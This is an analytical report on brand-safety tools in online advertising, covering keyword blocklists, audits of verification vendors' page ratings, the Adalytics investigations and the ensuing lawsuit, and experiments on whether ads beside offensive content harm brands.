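Marketers readily add words to their blocklists after a frightening event but seldom remove them. "Paris" was still on many lists during the 2024 Olympics. The Media Leader attributes this to the terror attacks of 2015 and a Reuters manager attributes it to the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, so the word had been on the lists for at least five years.

Incentives explain much of this. An advertiser that refuses a harmless page loses almost nothing, because the software spends the money on another page, but the publisher loses the revenue. A marketer who removes "Manchester" from a list of blocked keywords gains little, but may be blamed if an ad then appears beside a report on the 2017 bombing. In a recent industry poll, 47% of agencies and 42% of advertisers said they did not intend to relax their settings for news.

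Newsworks reported in 2026 that one advertiser had a blocklist of 34,000 words in 22 languages. Allan, who heads Newsworks, points out that this is more than the average British adult's active vocabulary. The comparison is a little unfair, since an even split would leave about 1,500 words per language. Even so, if each of those 1,500 words appeared in one harmless article in 5,000, independently of the others, together they would block about 26% of harmless articles.

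Keyword lists can wrongly flag sports reports, which often use words such as "shoot", "strike" and "attack". Reach, Britain's largest newspaper publisher, said that keyword lists had wrongly flagged 45% of its coverage of the Euro 2024 football final.

### The $2.8 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the damage is that keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. CHEQ commissioned the study and carried it out with the Merrick School of Business at the University of Baltimore. CHEQ sells an AI-based alternative to keyword lists, so it gains if advertisers believe the lists are wasteful. The calculation relies partly on CHEQ's own data, so the university's involvement does not make the estimate fully independent.

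The method is short. The study estimates that 40% of space on leading news sites is safe, that keyword lists wrongly block 57% of this safe content, and that 80% of ads are subject to such lists. It then applies these shares to the $12 billion that US publishers earned from online ads:

$$0.40 \times 0.57 \times 0.80 \times \$12\text{ billion} \approx \$2.2\text{ billion}$$

The result is $0.6 billion less than the published figure. CHEQ may have left out the 80%. Multiplying revenue by only the other two shares gives $2.7 billion for the United States and $98 million for Japan, which is exactly the Japanese loss CHEQ reports.

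The inputs are doubtful too. More than half of the $12 billion went to consumer magazines, not newspapers. According to the study, about 23% of all content is wrongly blocked. But in the same report, an executive at Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, says a standard list blocks at most 20% of its site, including articles the advertiser would be right to avoid. The calculation also treats a blocked ad as a total loss, although another advertiser can often buy the space for less.

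Keyword blocking clearly costs publishers money, but the $2.8 billion estimate of their losses is too weak to rely on as heavily as people do. A commentary in Fortune (2025) stated it as fact. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026), an academic study of verification vendors, more carefully attributes it to an industry report. Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of the revenue lost in 2025 or 2026.

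The most detailed recent test was run by Reuters and the verification vendor Integral Ad Science, and reported in AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*. A typical keyword list would have blocked 54% of the Reuters news pages that the vendor's software, which assesses the meaning of a whole article, had rated suitable. In the lifestyle section, it would have blocked only 4.27% of suitable pages, but these accounted for 13.5% of the section's impressions. Counting pages can therefore understate the loss as well as exaggerate it.

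Both partners had a stake in the result, since Reuters sells ad space and Integral Ad Science sells a replacement for keyword lists. They ran no live campaigns, so the study measures what a keyword list would block but not how many advertisers use one. Reuters' Phil Andraos said advertisers seem to use extensive lists "in the majority of cases", while Integral Ad Science said keywords alone block just 0.25% of the impressions it handles. Both could be right if news is a small part of Integral Ad Science's business. If news made up 2% of its impressions and all the blocking happened there, keywords would block one news impression in eight.

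### Lists in Performance Max

An advertiser's choice of list also depends on what the buying software allows. For Performance Max, Google's most automated campaign type, Google describes only controls that exclude sites and channels. An advertiser can block specific sites, apps, videos and YouTube channels, as well as words in the content and categories such as "tragedy and conflict". None of these settings limits a campaign to approved sites, so JPMorgan could not use its list of 3,000 channels there. Google also warns that it can't guarantee to block everything an advertiser excludes.

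The default is permissive. Performance Max starts on "Maximum inventory", the broadest of three settings, which leaves out only what Google considers highly sensitive.

In Performance Max, advertisers can exclude sites and channels only for a whole account, not for a single campaign. Google has confirmed this, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Clarifies Docs Around Placement Exclusions After Confusion*, although Google's *Exclude specific webpages and videos* describes campaign-level exclusions for campaigns generally. A bank that wanted a strict Performance Max list for its mortgages and a loose one for its student accounts would therefore need two Google Ads accounts.

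An account can hold 65,000 exclusions, according to Google's *Exclude placements at the account level*. Matching JPMorgan's cut would require excluding about 395,000 sites, six times that limit. Large advertisers and agencies can exclude that many through a manager account, which can hold three lists of 250,000 each, but any site that opened afterward would still be eligible for ads. New exclusions typically take up to 12 hours to take effect, and advertisers cannot exclude all of a Google-owned domain such as youtube.com.

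To write a good exclusion list, an advertiser needs to know where its ads have been running. Performance Max has a placement report, and advertisers have been able to split it by network since 2026, according to Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*. But Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* explains that the report counts only impressions, so an advertiser can't use it to repeat JPMorgan's first step of discarding sites where nobody did more than see the ad. The report also combines Gmail, some YouTube formats and other Google properties into one line. Sites whose publishers choose to hide their names from advertisers appear only as "anonymous.google", so the advertiser can't open and check them.

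## Verification vendors and the accuracy of their ratings

An advertiser that cannot check thousands of sites itself can pay a verification vendor to rate them. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) are two of the most widely used. Their software is supposed to judge what a whole page is about, which a list of blocked words cannot do.

### What the vendors sell

A vendor first collects a page's text and details such as its title. The vendor's software, which combines language models and fixed rules, then gives the page a risk level in categories such as violence or drugs, according to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*. The vendor stores these ratings on its own servers.

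The advertiser decides which categories and risk levels to avoid. A beer company might refuse articles about drunk driving but accept articles about war. With pre-bid filtering, the DSP looks up the stored rating for the page's address and does not bid if the page breaks the advertiser's rules.

Post-bid verification happens after the advertiser has won the impression. A piece of the vendor's code, called a tag, is delivered with the ad and runs on the page where the ad will appear. Depending on what the advertiser has bought, the tag can either stop the ad from displaying or only record where it ran. The vendor then reports what share of the ads appeared on unsafe pages.

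The post-bid check can catch a DSP that ignored its instructions, or a seller that gave a false address. It is much less useful against a wrong rating, because DoubleVerify uses the same classification system for pre-bid and post-bid checks, according to its *Statement on Adalytics Report* (2025). If that system rates a hateful page as safe, the DSP bids on it, the tag lets the ad appear, and the report counts the impression as safe.

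### Who pays

Advertisers mostly pay verification vendors by volume. DoubleVerify (2026) reported revenue of $748.3 million for 2025, when it measured 9.5 trillion ads at an average fee of about 7 cents per thousand. For the earlier example of a £10,000 campaign with 2,000,000 impressions, that fee would come to $140, about 1% of the budget.

The vendor earns the same 7 cents whether or not the pages are safe, and whether or not it rated them correctly. Its main financial reason to be accurate is that customers might otherwise leave. That could be a strong reason for DoubleVerify, whose 100 largest customers brought in an average of $4.5 million each and together made up about 60% of its revenue, according to its *DV 2025 Annual Report*. But customers can only leave over mistakes they know about, and most would look for them in the vendor's own reports.

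According to Digiday's *New Adalytics report raises new questions about use of AI systems*, one person at a brand suggested paying the vendor each time it blocked something, but acknowledged that this could also set bad precedents. A vendor paid that way would earn more by blocking harmless pages.

Verification vendors also sell to publishers, who buy ratings of their own pages and tools for selling their ad space. These sales made up about 9% of DoubleVerify's revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Publishers want their pages to pass, while advertisers want bad pages to fail, so a vendor that serves both has a potential conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that DoubleVerify or IAS has changed ratings to please a publisher.

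### Pages without a rating

DoubleVerify rates a page only after a certain number of ads have appeared on it, because the company considers it infeasible to rate every page on the internet. It also has little financial reason to rate pages that show few ads. A page that shows 100 ads a month brings in less than a cent in fees, and rating it presumably costs about as much as rating a popular one.

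By default, an unrated page passes DoubleVerify's filter. Advertisers can choose to block unrated pages, and the company says most users of its page-level filter do. Some services instead give an unrated page the rating of its site. This works well enough for a site that publishes only recipes, but a site-wide rating is a poor guide to a particular page on a site where anyone can upload anything.

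### Three vendors, one article

Ratings usually pass between vendor and DSP out of public view, but some news sites include the ratings of their own articles in the requests their pages send to Google's ad server, and outsiders can read those requests. Michael Smith and colleagues, most of them at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, used these ratings to audit DoubleVerify, IAS and a third vendor, Oracle. They looked for ratings on the 250 most popular sites from a list of news domains, and a publisher gave them articles from four more sites. Their final sample had 4,352 articles on 51 domains, and at least one vendor had rated 3,219 of the articles.

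Of the rated articles, 43.99% had an unsafe rating from at least one vendor. The share was 52.14% on general news sites and 32.67% on specialist ones, such as business or entertainment sites. IAS had given that rating to 54% of the articles it assessed, including every article from the Daily Mail. The figure was just over 35% for DoubleVerify and 22% for Oracle, although the three had rated different sets of sites.

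Advertisers refuse less news than these figures suggest. IAS does not usually give an overall verdict, so Smith and colleagues counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any of 29 categories, even at low risk. The categories include politics and pop culture. An advertiser that avoided only terrorism and pornography would have accepted many of these articles.

Among the 672 articles with more than one rating, vendors disagreed on whether an article was safe in 22.98% of cases where two had rated it. Where all three had, at least one disagreed with the others in 41.57% of cases, but this figure is based on only 89 articles, all from Forbes, and a third rating adds another chance to disagree. Disagreement also varied with the vendors compared. Oracle and DoubleVerify differed on 14% of the articles that only those two had rated, while IAS and DoubleVerify differed on 37% of the Forbes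 articles that both had rated.

Even this overstates how well the vendors agree, because some agreement happens by chance. Two vendors that each marked 30% of articles as unsafe at random would agree 58% of the time. The researchers corrected for this with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, ratings should reach 0.8, and anything below 0.67 is too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. Oracle and DoubleVerify scored 0.53, Oracle and IAS 0.42, and IAS and DoubleVerify 0.19.

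The vendors might simply have different ideas of what "unsafe" covers. To test this, Smith and colleagues compared individual categories that at least two vendors shared, ignoring differences in risk level. They looked only at articles that at least one vendor had flagged in that category, since most articles have nothing to do with, say, drugs. The vendors disagreed in 231 of 369 comparisons, or 62.6%. These are some of the categories with more than a handful of articles, along with drugs, which had the highest rate of disagreement among categories with at least nine:

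| Category | Vendors compared | Disagreements | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Oracle, IAS | 8 of 9 | 0.19 |
| Hate speech | Oracle, IAS | 27 of 31 | 0.19 |
| Violence | IAS, DoubleVerify | 19 of 26 | 0.31 |
| Crime | Oracle, IAS | 37 of 61 | 0.50 |
| Death or injury | Oracle, DoubleVerify | 24 of 42 | 0.56 |

The result for hate speech is the most worrying, because advertisers bought these services partly to avoid such content. Reputable news sites seldom publish hate speech but often report on it, and software can easily confuse the two. The vendors might agree more often about an openly racist site.

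Smith and colleagues had no set of articles with agreed correct answers, so they could measure inconsistency between vendors but not accuracy. If every article has one right answer, however, one vendor must be wrong whenever two disagree. Two vendors that disagree on 22.98% of articles must therefore be wrong about 11.5% of the time on average, or more often if they are both wrong about some articles on which they agree. The error rate could be lower if the vendors have reasonable but different definitions of "unsafe".

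Some ratings were wrong by any definition. IAS rated an article about a Samsung Galaxy phone update as high risk for drugs. Oracle marked a New Yorker article about Black identity as unsafe because of crime. DoubleVerify did not classify an article about exploding Hezbollah pagers as about death or injury, although the article reported nine deaths and 2,750 injuries.

IAS was also inconsistent between its "Adult" and "Sexual Content" categories. Of the 179 articles it flagged in at least one of them, it rated 155 as safe in the other. Some of those articles discussed rape or sex trafficking. Perhaps IAS means different things by the two labels, but an advertiser who blocked only one category could easily have failed to block such articles.

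The pager explosions happened in September 2024, so at least some of the ratings are probably about two years old, and the vendors may have improved since. The sample also covers only publishers that chose to collect ratings. One of the researchers works for DeepSee, which classifies sites for the advertising industry and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Two million impressions with a filter

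Suppose the advertiser in the earlier example, with 2,000 unsafe impressions among its 2,000,000, buys a pre-bid filter that catches 95% of unsafe impressions and wrongly blocks 2% of safe ones. Both rates are invented for illustration, and the audit suggests that the rate of wrongful blocking is higher for news.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe impressions | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
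| Safe impressions | 39,960 | 1,958,040 | 1,998,000 |

The filter blocks most unsafe impressions but lets 100 through, and one is enough for a newspaper story. It also blocks 21 safe impressions for every unsafe one, and publishers bear most of the cost.

Some publishers can also lose much more than the 2% average. If news sites carried 5% of the safe impressions but received half of the wrongful blocks, they would lose 20% of their safe impressions to this filter.

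Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a product. This filter is right about 98% of impressions, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right about 99.9%, because so few are unsafe. Buyers told Digiday that vendors had not adequately answered their questions about accuracy. One wanted to know whether a 99% figure covered the whole web or only the sites the vendor had looked at.

Unrated pages make the result worse. If half of the 2,000 unsafe impressions are on pages the vendor has never rated, and the advertiser allows unrated pages, the filter catches 950 and misses 1,050. Blocking unrated pages would reduce the misses to 50, but if 5% of the safe impressions are also on unrated pages, it would block another 99,900 safe impressions.

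The advertiser would probably not learn about the misses from the vendor. If the vendor later checks the 100 impressions in the table using the same wrong ratings, it will report that every ad ran on a safe page.

### Ads on abusive wiki pages

In 2024, a multinational brand's head of global media asked Adalytics, a research firm that sells its own ad transparency service, to review where the brand's ads had run. The brand's agency, DSP and verification vendor had all told it that its campaigns were 100% safe.

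Adalytics' *"AI" brand safety technology* (2024) reports that a brand's ads had appeared on pages with crudely pornographic titles, even though the brand was paying for pre-bid filtering, keyword blocking and post-bid verification. Adalytics then looked for other advertisers on similar pages, mostly on Fandom, a site where fans write encyclopedias about games, films and television. Marketers from several large brands picked out pages they considered unsafe, and Adalytics recorded which ads appeared there and inspected the ads' code.

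Ads for companies including Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Disney ran on pages the marketers had objected to. One page's title called for the lynching of Black people, and another page repeated a racial slur 5,861 times. Many of the ads carried code from DoubleVerify or IAS. Digiday reported that the vendors' tools had marked some harmless Washington Post and Reuters pages as medium or high risk while rating some of the abusive wiki pages as low risk.

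DoubleVerify called the results "entirely manufactured" because the researcher had gone looking for racist terms. It also said that Adalytics had left out how the advertisers had set up their campaigns. For example, an advertiser can put a site on a list of exceptions, which overrides the content filter. The company said its preliminary analysis found that all the content shared with it was classified accurately.

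Adalytics explicitly did not claim to measure how often ads appeared on racist pages, so the complaint that it searched for racist terms is misplaced. Testing whether a filter misses racist pages requires looking at them. DoubleVerify's point about settings is stronger. As Adalytics acknowledged, vendor code in an ad does not prove that the advertiser had bought a filter, because the same code can measure fraud or whether the ad was visible. The best evidence therefore comes from the smaller group of brands that confirmed they were paying for filtering and blocking.

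Fandom said the examples came from old wikis with extremely little traffic, which is why its own moderation and Google's systems had not flagged them. It said less than 0.08% of its content had been flagged as inappropriate, and that most of those flags were false. On a site with 50 million pages, 0.08% is still 40,000 pages. Fandom then began turning off ads on low-traffic wikis that its flagging system did not cover, a rule similar to the fail-safe that advertisers had demanded of YouTube in 2017.

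### Ads on a site that hosted child abuse images

Adalytics came across a more serious case by accident. In late 2024 it was studying ads shown to bots, using the archive of URLScan.io, a service whose bot visits web pages and saves screenshots. Some of the screenshots were of pages on ImgBB, a free site where people can upload images anonymously, and showed ads beside pornography. One page, archived that November, had ads alongside what appeared to be sexual abuse of a young child.

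The researchers closed the page and reported it to the FBI and child protection organisations. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined some of the reported images and believed they met Canada's legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Adalytics' *Are ad tech vendors facilitating or monitoring ads on a website* (2025) included no such images and did not identify the pages.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, notified ImgBB of two abuse images in 2021, five in 2022 and 20 in 2023, and published the totals each year. Adalytics found that ads had run on the site since 2017. The advertisers included Mastercard, Starbucks, PepsiCo and the US Department of Homeland Security.

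Several advertisers told Adalytics that their vendors had marked 100% of their measured impressions on ImgBB as safe or suitable. Archived pages showed that some of these advertisers' ads had run beside explicit sexual content. The advertisers could not easily have checked this, because some of their suppliers, including Amazon, did not tell them which pages the ads had appeared on. ImgBB also lets people hide their images from search engines, so someone without the exact address might never find the page.

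DoubleVerify replied on the day of publication, 7 February 2025. It pointed out that Adalytics had presented no data explicitly showing a DoubleVerify client's ad beside child abuse material. It also said that a tag may only be measuring an ad, and that an ad's appearance on a pornographic page might reflect the client's own settings. DoubleVerify said it had correctly classed some of these pages as adult content. Ads on ImgBB made up 0.000047% of the ads it had measured in the previous 30 days, and it said the vast majority of those on ImgBB had run beside neutral content.

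That percentage sounds negligible because DoubleVerify measures so many ads. At the company's average volume for 2025, it would equal about 370,000 ads a month. If 1% of those had run beside pornography, that would be 3,700 ads. At 7 cents per thousand ads, DoubleVerify would have collected about $26 a month in fees from the site, so it is unlikely to have left the site available for the money. More probably, it gave the site almost no attention because the fees were so small.

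US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent letters the same day to DoubleVerify, IAS, Amazon, Google and two industry bodies, TAG and the Media Rating Council, according to AdExchanger's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Ad Tech Vendors Allegedly Monetizing CSAM*. In the letter to DoubleVerify, published by the US Senate (2025), they gave the company a week to explain how the ads got there and how much it had earned from measuring ads on sites known to host such images. They also asked whether DoubleVerify reviewed the child protection charity's annual figures, and objected that it generally withheld detailed page-level data from clients. In the letter to TAG, also published by the Senate, they wrote that at least nine companies with TAG certificates had reportedly helped place ads on ImgBB.

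The question about the annual figures was a good one, because a person reading them could have found ImgBB without any software. Vendors could not sensibly block every site listed, since even sites that moderate carefully can receive notices. A notice means that the charity's staff looked at a reported image and judged it to be abuse material, not that the site tolerates such images. But vendors could have used the list to decide which small, anonymous image sites to examine first.

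Once the case was public, the vendors acted quickly. IAS said it had "immediately" made the sites ineligible for ads, according to MediaPost's *Lawmakers Blast Google, Amazon, Others Over Child Sex Site Ads*. DoubleVerify blocked the site for its customers while it investigated, and announced a new category that would let advertisers avoid all file-sharing sites. Both companies resorted to excluding whole sites, which they could have done years earlier.

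### DoubleVerify sues Adalytics

DoubleVerify's lawsuit against Adalytics is about a later March 2025 report on ads shown to bots. Adalytics wrote that many ads carrying code from DoubleVerify and other vendors had reached bots, including ones that identified themselves as bots. It added that log files and invoices suggested advertisers had paid for such impressions.

DoubleVerify argues that Adalytics's report misled readers by ignoring what DoubleVerify does after an ad has run, when it removes bot impressions from the bill or flags them so that the advertiser can claim a refund. The company says it did this for every impression in the report that it could find in its records. It also alleges that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as ads from its customers had no apparent connection to it. Adalytics, quoted in MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*, responds that DoubleVerify "does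 not dispute the core factual finding" that the ads reached bots.

On 27 April 2026, federal judge Theodore Chuang allowed most of DoubleVerify's case against Adalytics to proceed, including the claims for defamation and false advertising. He dismissed the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, because DoubleVerify had not identified a specific relationship it would probably have formed without the alleged interference. The legal blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026) summarises the ruling.

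The court has not yet decided whether Adalytics was wrong. At this stage it considers only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, and Chuang found some of the allegations sufficient but not "overly compelling". DoubleVerify must still prove its case, which may require it to produce billing records that outsiders have never seen.

The ruling also affects anyone else who tests vendors. Adalytics had warned readers not to draw conclusions about cause or blame, but Chuang found the warning insufficient because it did not specifically reject the implication that DoubleVerify's customers were paying for bots. Chuang also counted against Adalytics the allegation that it had shown a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. A careful tester can avoid both problems, but the cost of defending a lawsuit could still deter a small firm or a university from publishing.

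### What vendors may call "brand safety"

Vendors that rely on text have difficulty rating ImgBB because a page there may contain one photograph and almost no words.

The Media Rating Council, which also accredited YouTube's controls, audits vendors under two standards. The 2012 standard covers services that classify sites or apps using keywords and other text. It has no requirements for images, video or audio, and does not mention safety. The 2018 standard covers services that examine individual pages, including their images, video and audio.

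Vendors with only the first kind of accreditation often described their services as "brand safety" anyway. In 2024, for instance, Adalytics found DoubleVerify advertising its accreditation for "property-level brand safety and suitability" (a property is a site or an app).

In October 2025 the council gave vendors until April 2026 to stop calling text-based services "brand safety" or implying that they examine all of a page's content (Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues, *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*, 2025). The council will withdraw accreditation from any vendor that continues. Vendors must also tell customers that these services ignore images, video and audio, how often they revisit pages, and when an unrated page has been given its site's rating.

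The last of these disclosures is probably the most useful to advertisers. A report that 100% of ads on ImgBB were safe would mean much less to a customer who knew that most of the pages had inherited the site's rating.

The policy changes what vendors may claim but not how accurate their ratings are. Vendors may still say that text-based services measure "suitability" if they include the disclosures, and a busy marketer may not notice the difference. Accreditation is also voluntary. Ivie and colleagues wrote that few organisations had submitted services for audit under the stricter standard and even fewer had passed. The vendor Zefr has passed, receiving in 2026 the first accreditation given to an outside company for rating individual YouTube videos, according to TechIntelPro's *Zefr Earns MRC Accreditation for YouTube Content Level Brand Safety*.

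### AI slop and the premium grade

In an analysis published with the ANA in July 2026, TAG graded more than 70% of ad impressions on AI slop (mass-produced AI content) as premium. It based the grade on invalid traffic (mostly bots), viewability and measurability, so an impression could earn it if a real person had probably loaded the page, the ad had appeared on the screen, and a vendor had been able to measure it. A caption in Rijo's 2026 explainer attributes the result to "brand safety filters", which the analysis did not test.

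Slop sites do well on these tests, none of which measures page content. Only 0.05% of their traffic was invalid, compared with 0.32% on clean sites.

Brand safety filters would probably pass most AI slop, and under brand safety standards that would be correct. The pages usually cover recipes, travel, hairstyles and parenting, and EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising* describes them as "technically brand safe". Ads on these pages waste advertisers' money, but the pages don't contain hate speech or similar material that the filters are meant to block.

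Vendors have begun to sell filters for AI slop too. IAS made one generally available in May 2026, although it then covered only English text on the open web, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time*. Many buyers may not need one, because TAG found that 88% of slop was also on made-for-advertising sites, which buyers can already exclude. The remaining 12% would be between 0.16% and 0.29% of programmatic spending on the open web. Well-known publishers had almost no slop, so an inclusion list of them would avoid nearly all of it.

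The range in TAG's headline estimate, 1.3% to 2.4% of spending, reflects the same choice between rating sites and rating pages. DeepSee got the higher figure by classifying whole sites, while another company, Mobian, got the lower one by evaluating individual pages and having people check those it flagged. Some of the gap may come from ordinary pages on sites that DeepSee classed as slop, but the two companies may also judge slop differently.

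## Whether a bad placement harms the advertiser

Advertisers pay for lists and filters because they assume that an ad beside the wrong content harms them. The bidding formula represented this harm as H, which nobody could price. Researchers have since measured parts of it. A bad placement might make people forget the ad, lower their opinion of the brand, put them off buying, or cause a scandal among people who never saw the ad. Most experiments measure only memory, opinion and what people say they would buy.

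### Ads before Isis videos

The experiment closest to the 2017 placements found almost no effect. Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), in *Brand safety*, showed eight short videos to each of 200 people, aged 19 to 79, in laboratories in Chicago and Austin. Two videos were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about Isis. Some of the Isis material was propaganda that YouTube had removed, though none was graphically violent. Each video followed a seven-second pre-roll ad that viewers could not skip. The researchers varied which ad came before which kind of video.

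Afterwards, participants listed the brands they remembered, first unaided and then with the product category as a cue. They also picked out the advertised brands from a list of 16, half of them decoys, and rated each brand from 1 to 6.

| Measure | Neutral video | Violent | Sexual | Isis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided recall | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 21.3% |
| Recall with a cue | 50.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 49.0% |
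| Recognition | 70.0% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| Opinion of the brand (1–6) | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.38 | 4.53 |
| Intention to buy | 37.7% | 33.5% | 36.1% | 37.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could detect larger effects, since unaided recall ranged from 12.8% for one pair of ads to 31.7% for another. But recognition was seven points lower for ads shown before Isis videos than for ads shown before neutral ones, so the Isis videos could still have modestly reduced memory of the ads.

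The finding on opinion is harder to apply to real life. Participants could think less of a brand for sponsoring Isis only if they remembered which of eight ads had come before which video, and they could name fewer than a quarter of the brands without prompting. They also knew they were in a laboratory, so they had little reason to think the brand had chosen the video.

In an Australian experiment during the 2017 boycott, the research firm Nature showed one group an ad alone and another group the same ad followed by an offensive YouTube video. Among the 750 participants, the video had no effect on feelings about the brand, according to Mumbrella's *Ads followed by offensive content don’t affect brand sentiment, local study suggests*.

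### Experiments that found harm

Other academic researchers did find harm. In two experiments reported in *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, Lee, Kim and Lim (2021) found that people who saw an ad next to offensive content blamed the brand more, felt worse about it and were more inclined to criticise it to others. Participants could believe the brand had approved or overlooked the placement even when it seemed accidental. However, the harm appeared only when people found the ad intrusive. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) gives the example of a pet ad next to a post raising awareness of animal abuse. The post was well meant, so the problem was probably the clash with the ad.

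Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami (2023) reported harm from much milder content. They put a 15-second McDonald's ad in the middle of a news story about children and tested it on 311 people. In one version, the children had a friendly encounter with a police officer, and in the other they got poor service from a dentist. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's *Current Issue Summary* (2023), negative content lowered people's valuation of the brand, their loyalty to it and the price they would pay. But the experiment compared the negative story only with a pleasant one, so it cannot show whether the negative story hurt McDonald's or the pleasant one helped it.

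*Brands in Unsafe Places* (Grewal, Vana and Stephen, 2025) reports the most extensive set of experiments. In one, 299 people saw a real AT&T ad in a Twitter feed, below a post about either recent antisemitic behaviour or Hanukkah. On a seven-point scale, they rated AT&T 3.90 when the post was about antisemitic behaviour and 4.80 when it was about Hanukkah. That difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is large for a single screenshot.

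Another experiment used a placement from 2018, in which an ad for Nissan and a Disney film interrupted a YouTube video by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. Of 351 participants, some saw a screenshot of the ad in the video, some only read about the incident, and the rest saw the ad without learning where it had run. On average, those who saw the screenshot rated Nissan 3.70, those who read about the incident rated it 3.73, and the rest rated it 4.58. Reading about the placement therefore lowered ratings about as much as seeing it.

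### Why the results differ

Bellman and colleagues suggest that it matters whether an ad runs before or during violent or sexual content. Violent and sexual television programmes can leave viewers excited and distracted, so they take in less of an ad that interrupts the programme. A pre-roll ad finishes before the distraction starts. Readings from sensors on participants' fingers supported this explanation, since the violent and sexual videos raised arousal but the ads before them did not.

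This could explain why Johnson and colleagues found harm from an ad in the middle of a story. It cannot explain the Nissan result, because people who only read about Duke's video had no programme to distract them. These readers seem to have drawn a conclusion about the company.

A better explanation for the Nissan result is that participants were paying attention to the placement. They considered one brand and one video, and those who read the description were told that something had gone wrong. Bellman's participants watched eight ads in a row and had to make any connection themselves. The Nissan experiment is therefore more like reading a newspaper report about a bad placement than casually watching YouTube.

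The studies differ on whether blame explains the harm. Lee and colleagues found that it partly does, but in a separate experiment Grewal and colleagues found that unsafe content did not change how responsible people held the brand for the placement. A fall in trust explained most of the lower ratings. If that is right, a company gains little by pointing out that an algorithm chose the video.

Outside the laboratory, the average effect looks tiny. Grewal and colleagues collected 6.7 million tweets that mentioned 86 brands in the week before and after publicised incidents. Software scored each tweet from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The average score fell by 0.003 to 0.011, depending on the number of days compared. The largest fall is about half of 1% of the scale, and it is statistically significant largely because there were so many tweets.

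A real scandal may barely change the average if few tweets are about it. For example, if 1% of the tweets were about the incident and each scored one point lower than usual, the average would fall by only 0.01. But there is no sign in the data that most people talking about these brands had turned against them. The drop in tweets expressing trust was no longer detectable when the researchers compared full weeks.

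Surveys produce much more alarming figures. In one by the media agency Hearts & Science, 70% of respondents said they would not buy or recommend a brand that appeared near offensive content, according to AdExchanger. A YouGov poll of 2,269 American adults in April 2017, reported by MarketingProfs, found that 30% considered an ad near such content some kind of endorsement, 33% thought it might be, and 20% did not. These questions draw attention to the placement, and respondents face no consequences for their answers, so the results are weak evidence of what people would do in a shop.

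### Ads beside serious news

Johnson's dentist story suggests that even mildly unpleasant news might hurt a brand, but much larger studies have found no such effect. In a 2024 test, the marketing group Stagwell showed about 50,000 Americans ads beside news stories. Fortune reports that key brand measures were no different for ads beside stories about shootings or war in the Middle East than for ads beside business, sport or entertainment stories. Among the youngest adults, intention to buy was 65% for ads beside stories about the Middle East and 67% for ads beside crime stories, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Study Finds Current Brand Safety Standards Are Unnecessarily Broad*.

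Stagwell repeated the study with 22,116 British adults, about 2,450 for each news topic. With groups that large, a difference of about three percentage points in intention to buy would normally show up, so any harm the study missed is probably small. The Media Leader notes that Stagwell removed the publishers' names so that trust in a particular newspaper could not affect the answers. The study therefore leaves out the effect of that trust, which advertisers may be paying for. Another study, of 9,876 adults in Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Vietnam, also found no difference, according to a sponsored article in the South China Morning Post in 2025.

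Stagwell has publishing partners and campaigns for advertisers to return to news, so it has an interest in these results. Publishers paid for some of the other research:

- ThinkNewsBrands, which markets Australian news publishers, found an average difference of 1.6% between serious and lighter news across eight brand measures, as B&T reports.
- The Daily Mail, working with Lumen Research, found that readers were equally likely to buy from brands beside controversial stories and brands beside "safe" ones.

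Companies that sell brand safety services tend to find that bad placements do harm advertisers. CHEQ, Magna & IPG Media Lab's *The Brand Safety Effect* (2018) claims a "2X decline" in intention to buy beside unsafe or unsuitable content, presumably meaning that it halved. BriefGlance's *The High Cost of Rage* (2026) reports a study in which ads beside polarising content got 25% less attention. According to TechIntelPro, Synexus, the company behind that study, sells a service that helps brands choose what to advertise beside.

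The funders' interests are a reason for caution, but both sides could be partly right because they tested different kinds of content, such as newspaper reports on war and polarising clickbait. *Brands in Unsafe Places*, a study by university researchers, compared hateful and merely upsetting content in one experiment. Among 327 people, Nissan's average rating was 3.80 when its ad ran in Duke's video, 4.47 when it ran in a sombre video about racism in medicine and deaths in childbirth, and 4.49 when people saw no surrounding content. The sombre video lowered people's mood but not their opinion of Nissan.

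The product can matter too. In the same research, a video about smoking cannabis lowered the rating of a fictional family restaurant from 4.69 to 4.25, but barely changed the rating of a version that advertised "Midnight Munchies". The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so this is only suggestive. According to the University of Georgia's *Making the best of bad vibes*, Cunha and Saint Clair argue that unpleasant images can even help a product such as medicine, which people may expect to be unpleasant if it works.

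The latest research on AI-made content is also mixed. In March 2026, the verification vendor Zefr and a research unit of the advertising group Omnicom published a survey of nearly 5,000 Americans in which ads beside some AI-generated content performed well, according to Screenvoice's *Brands May Actually Benefit from Advertising Next to AI Content, Per Study* (2026). Zefr sells tools for telling suitable content from unsuitable, so it benefits more from this result than it would from finding that all AI content is harmful or that all of it is harmless.

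### Customers who learn what a company funds

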